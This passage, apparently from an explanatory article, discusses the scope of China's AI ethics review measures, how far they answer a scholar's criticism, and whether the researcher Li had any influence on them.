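The biggest difference is in scope, because the measures mainly cover research and development, which is close to the narrow sense of ethics that Li finds too limited. A company developing a facial recognition system may need a review, but it is much less clear that a school buying the finished product would. Most facial recognition would probably not need the second review either. 中国电子报 lists three kinds of AI project that require this second review: systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions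 or health; algorithms that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. All three were already on the 2023 list.

The measures only partly address Jiang's criticism, which came seven months after they were announced. For example, reviewers must check whether the criteria for choosing training data are reasonable, but the text does not define "reasonable". More detail may follow, since the measures call for a system of AI ethics standards, and SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, a European analysis, predicts rapid growth in such standards. The ministry has also begun testing the system in provincial-level regions that host national pilot zones for AI, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May.

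The 2022 Opinions, which the agencies cite as a basis for their rules, had already called for both prevention and agile governance, so the overlap with Li and Liu's remedies is not evidence that Li influenced the measures. The association that co-sponsors Li's centre is one of the ten agencies, so Li could have had a way to contribute, but nothing shows that Li did.

Li has made no known public comment on the measures. The expert in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) is Wei Yiming, who praises the measures for adapting the general review rules to AI. It is also unclear what Li has published on ethics since 2024. Wang's article cites nothing by Li after that year, but Wang first submitted it in November 2024, so it could easily have missed later work.
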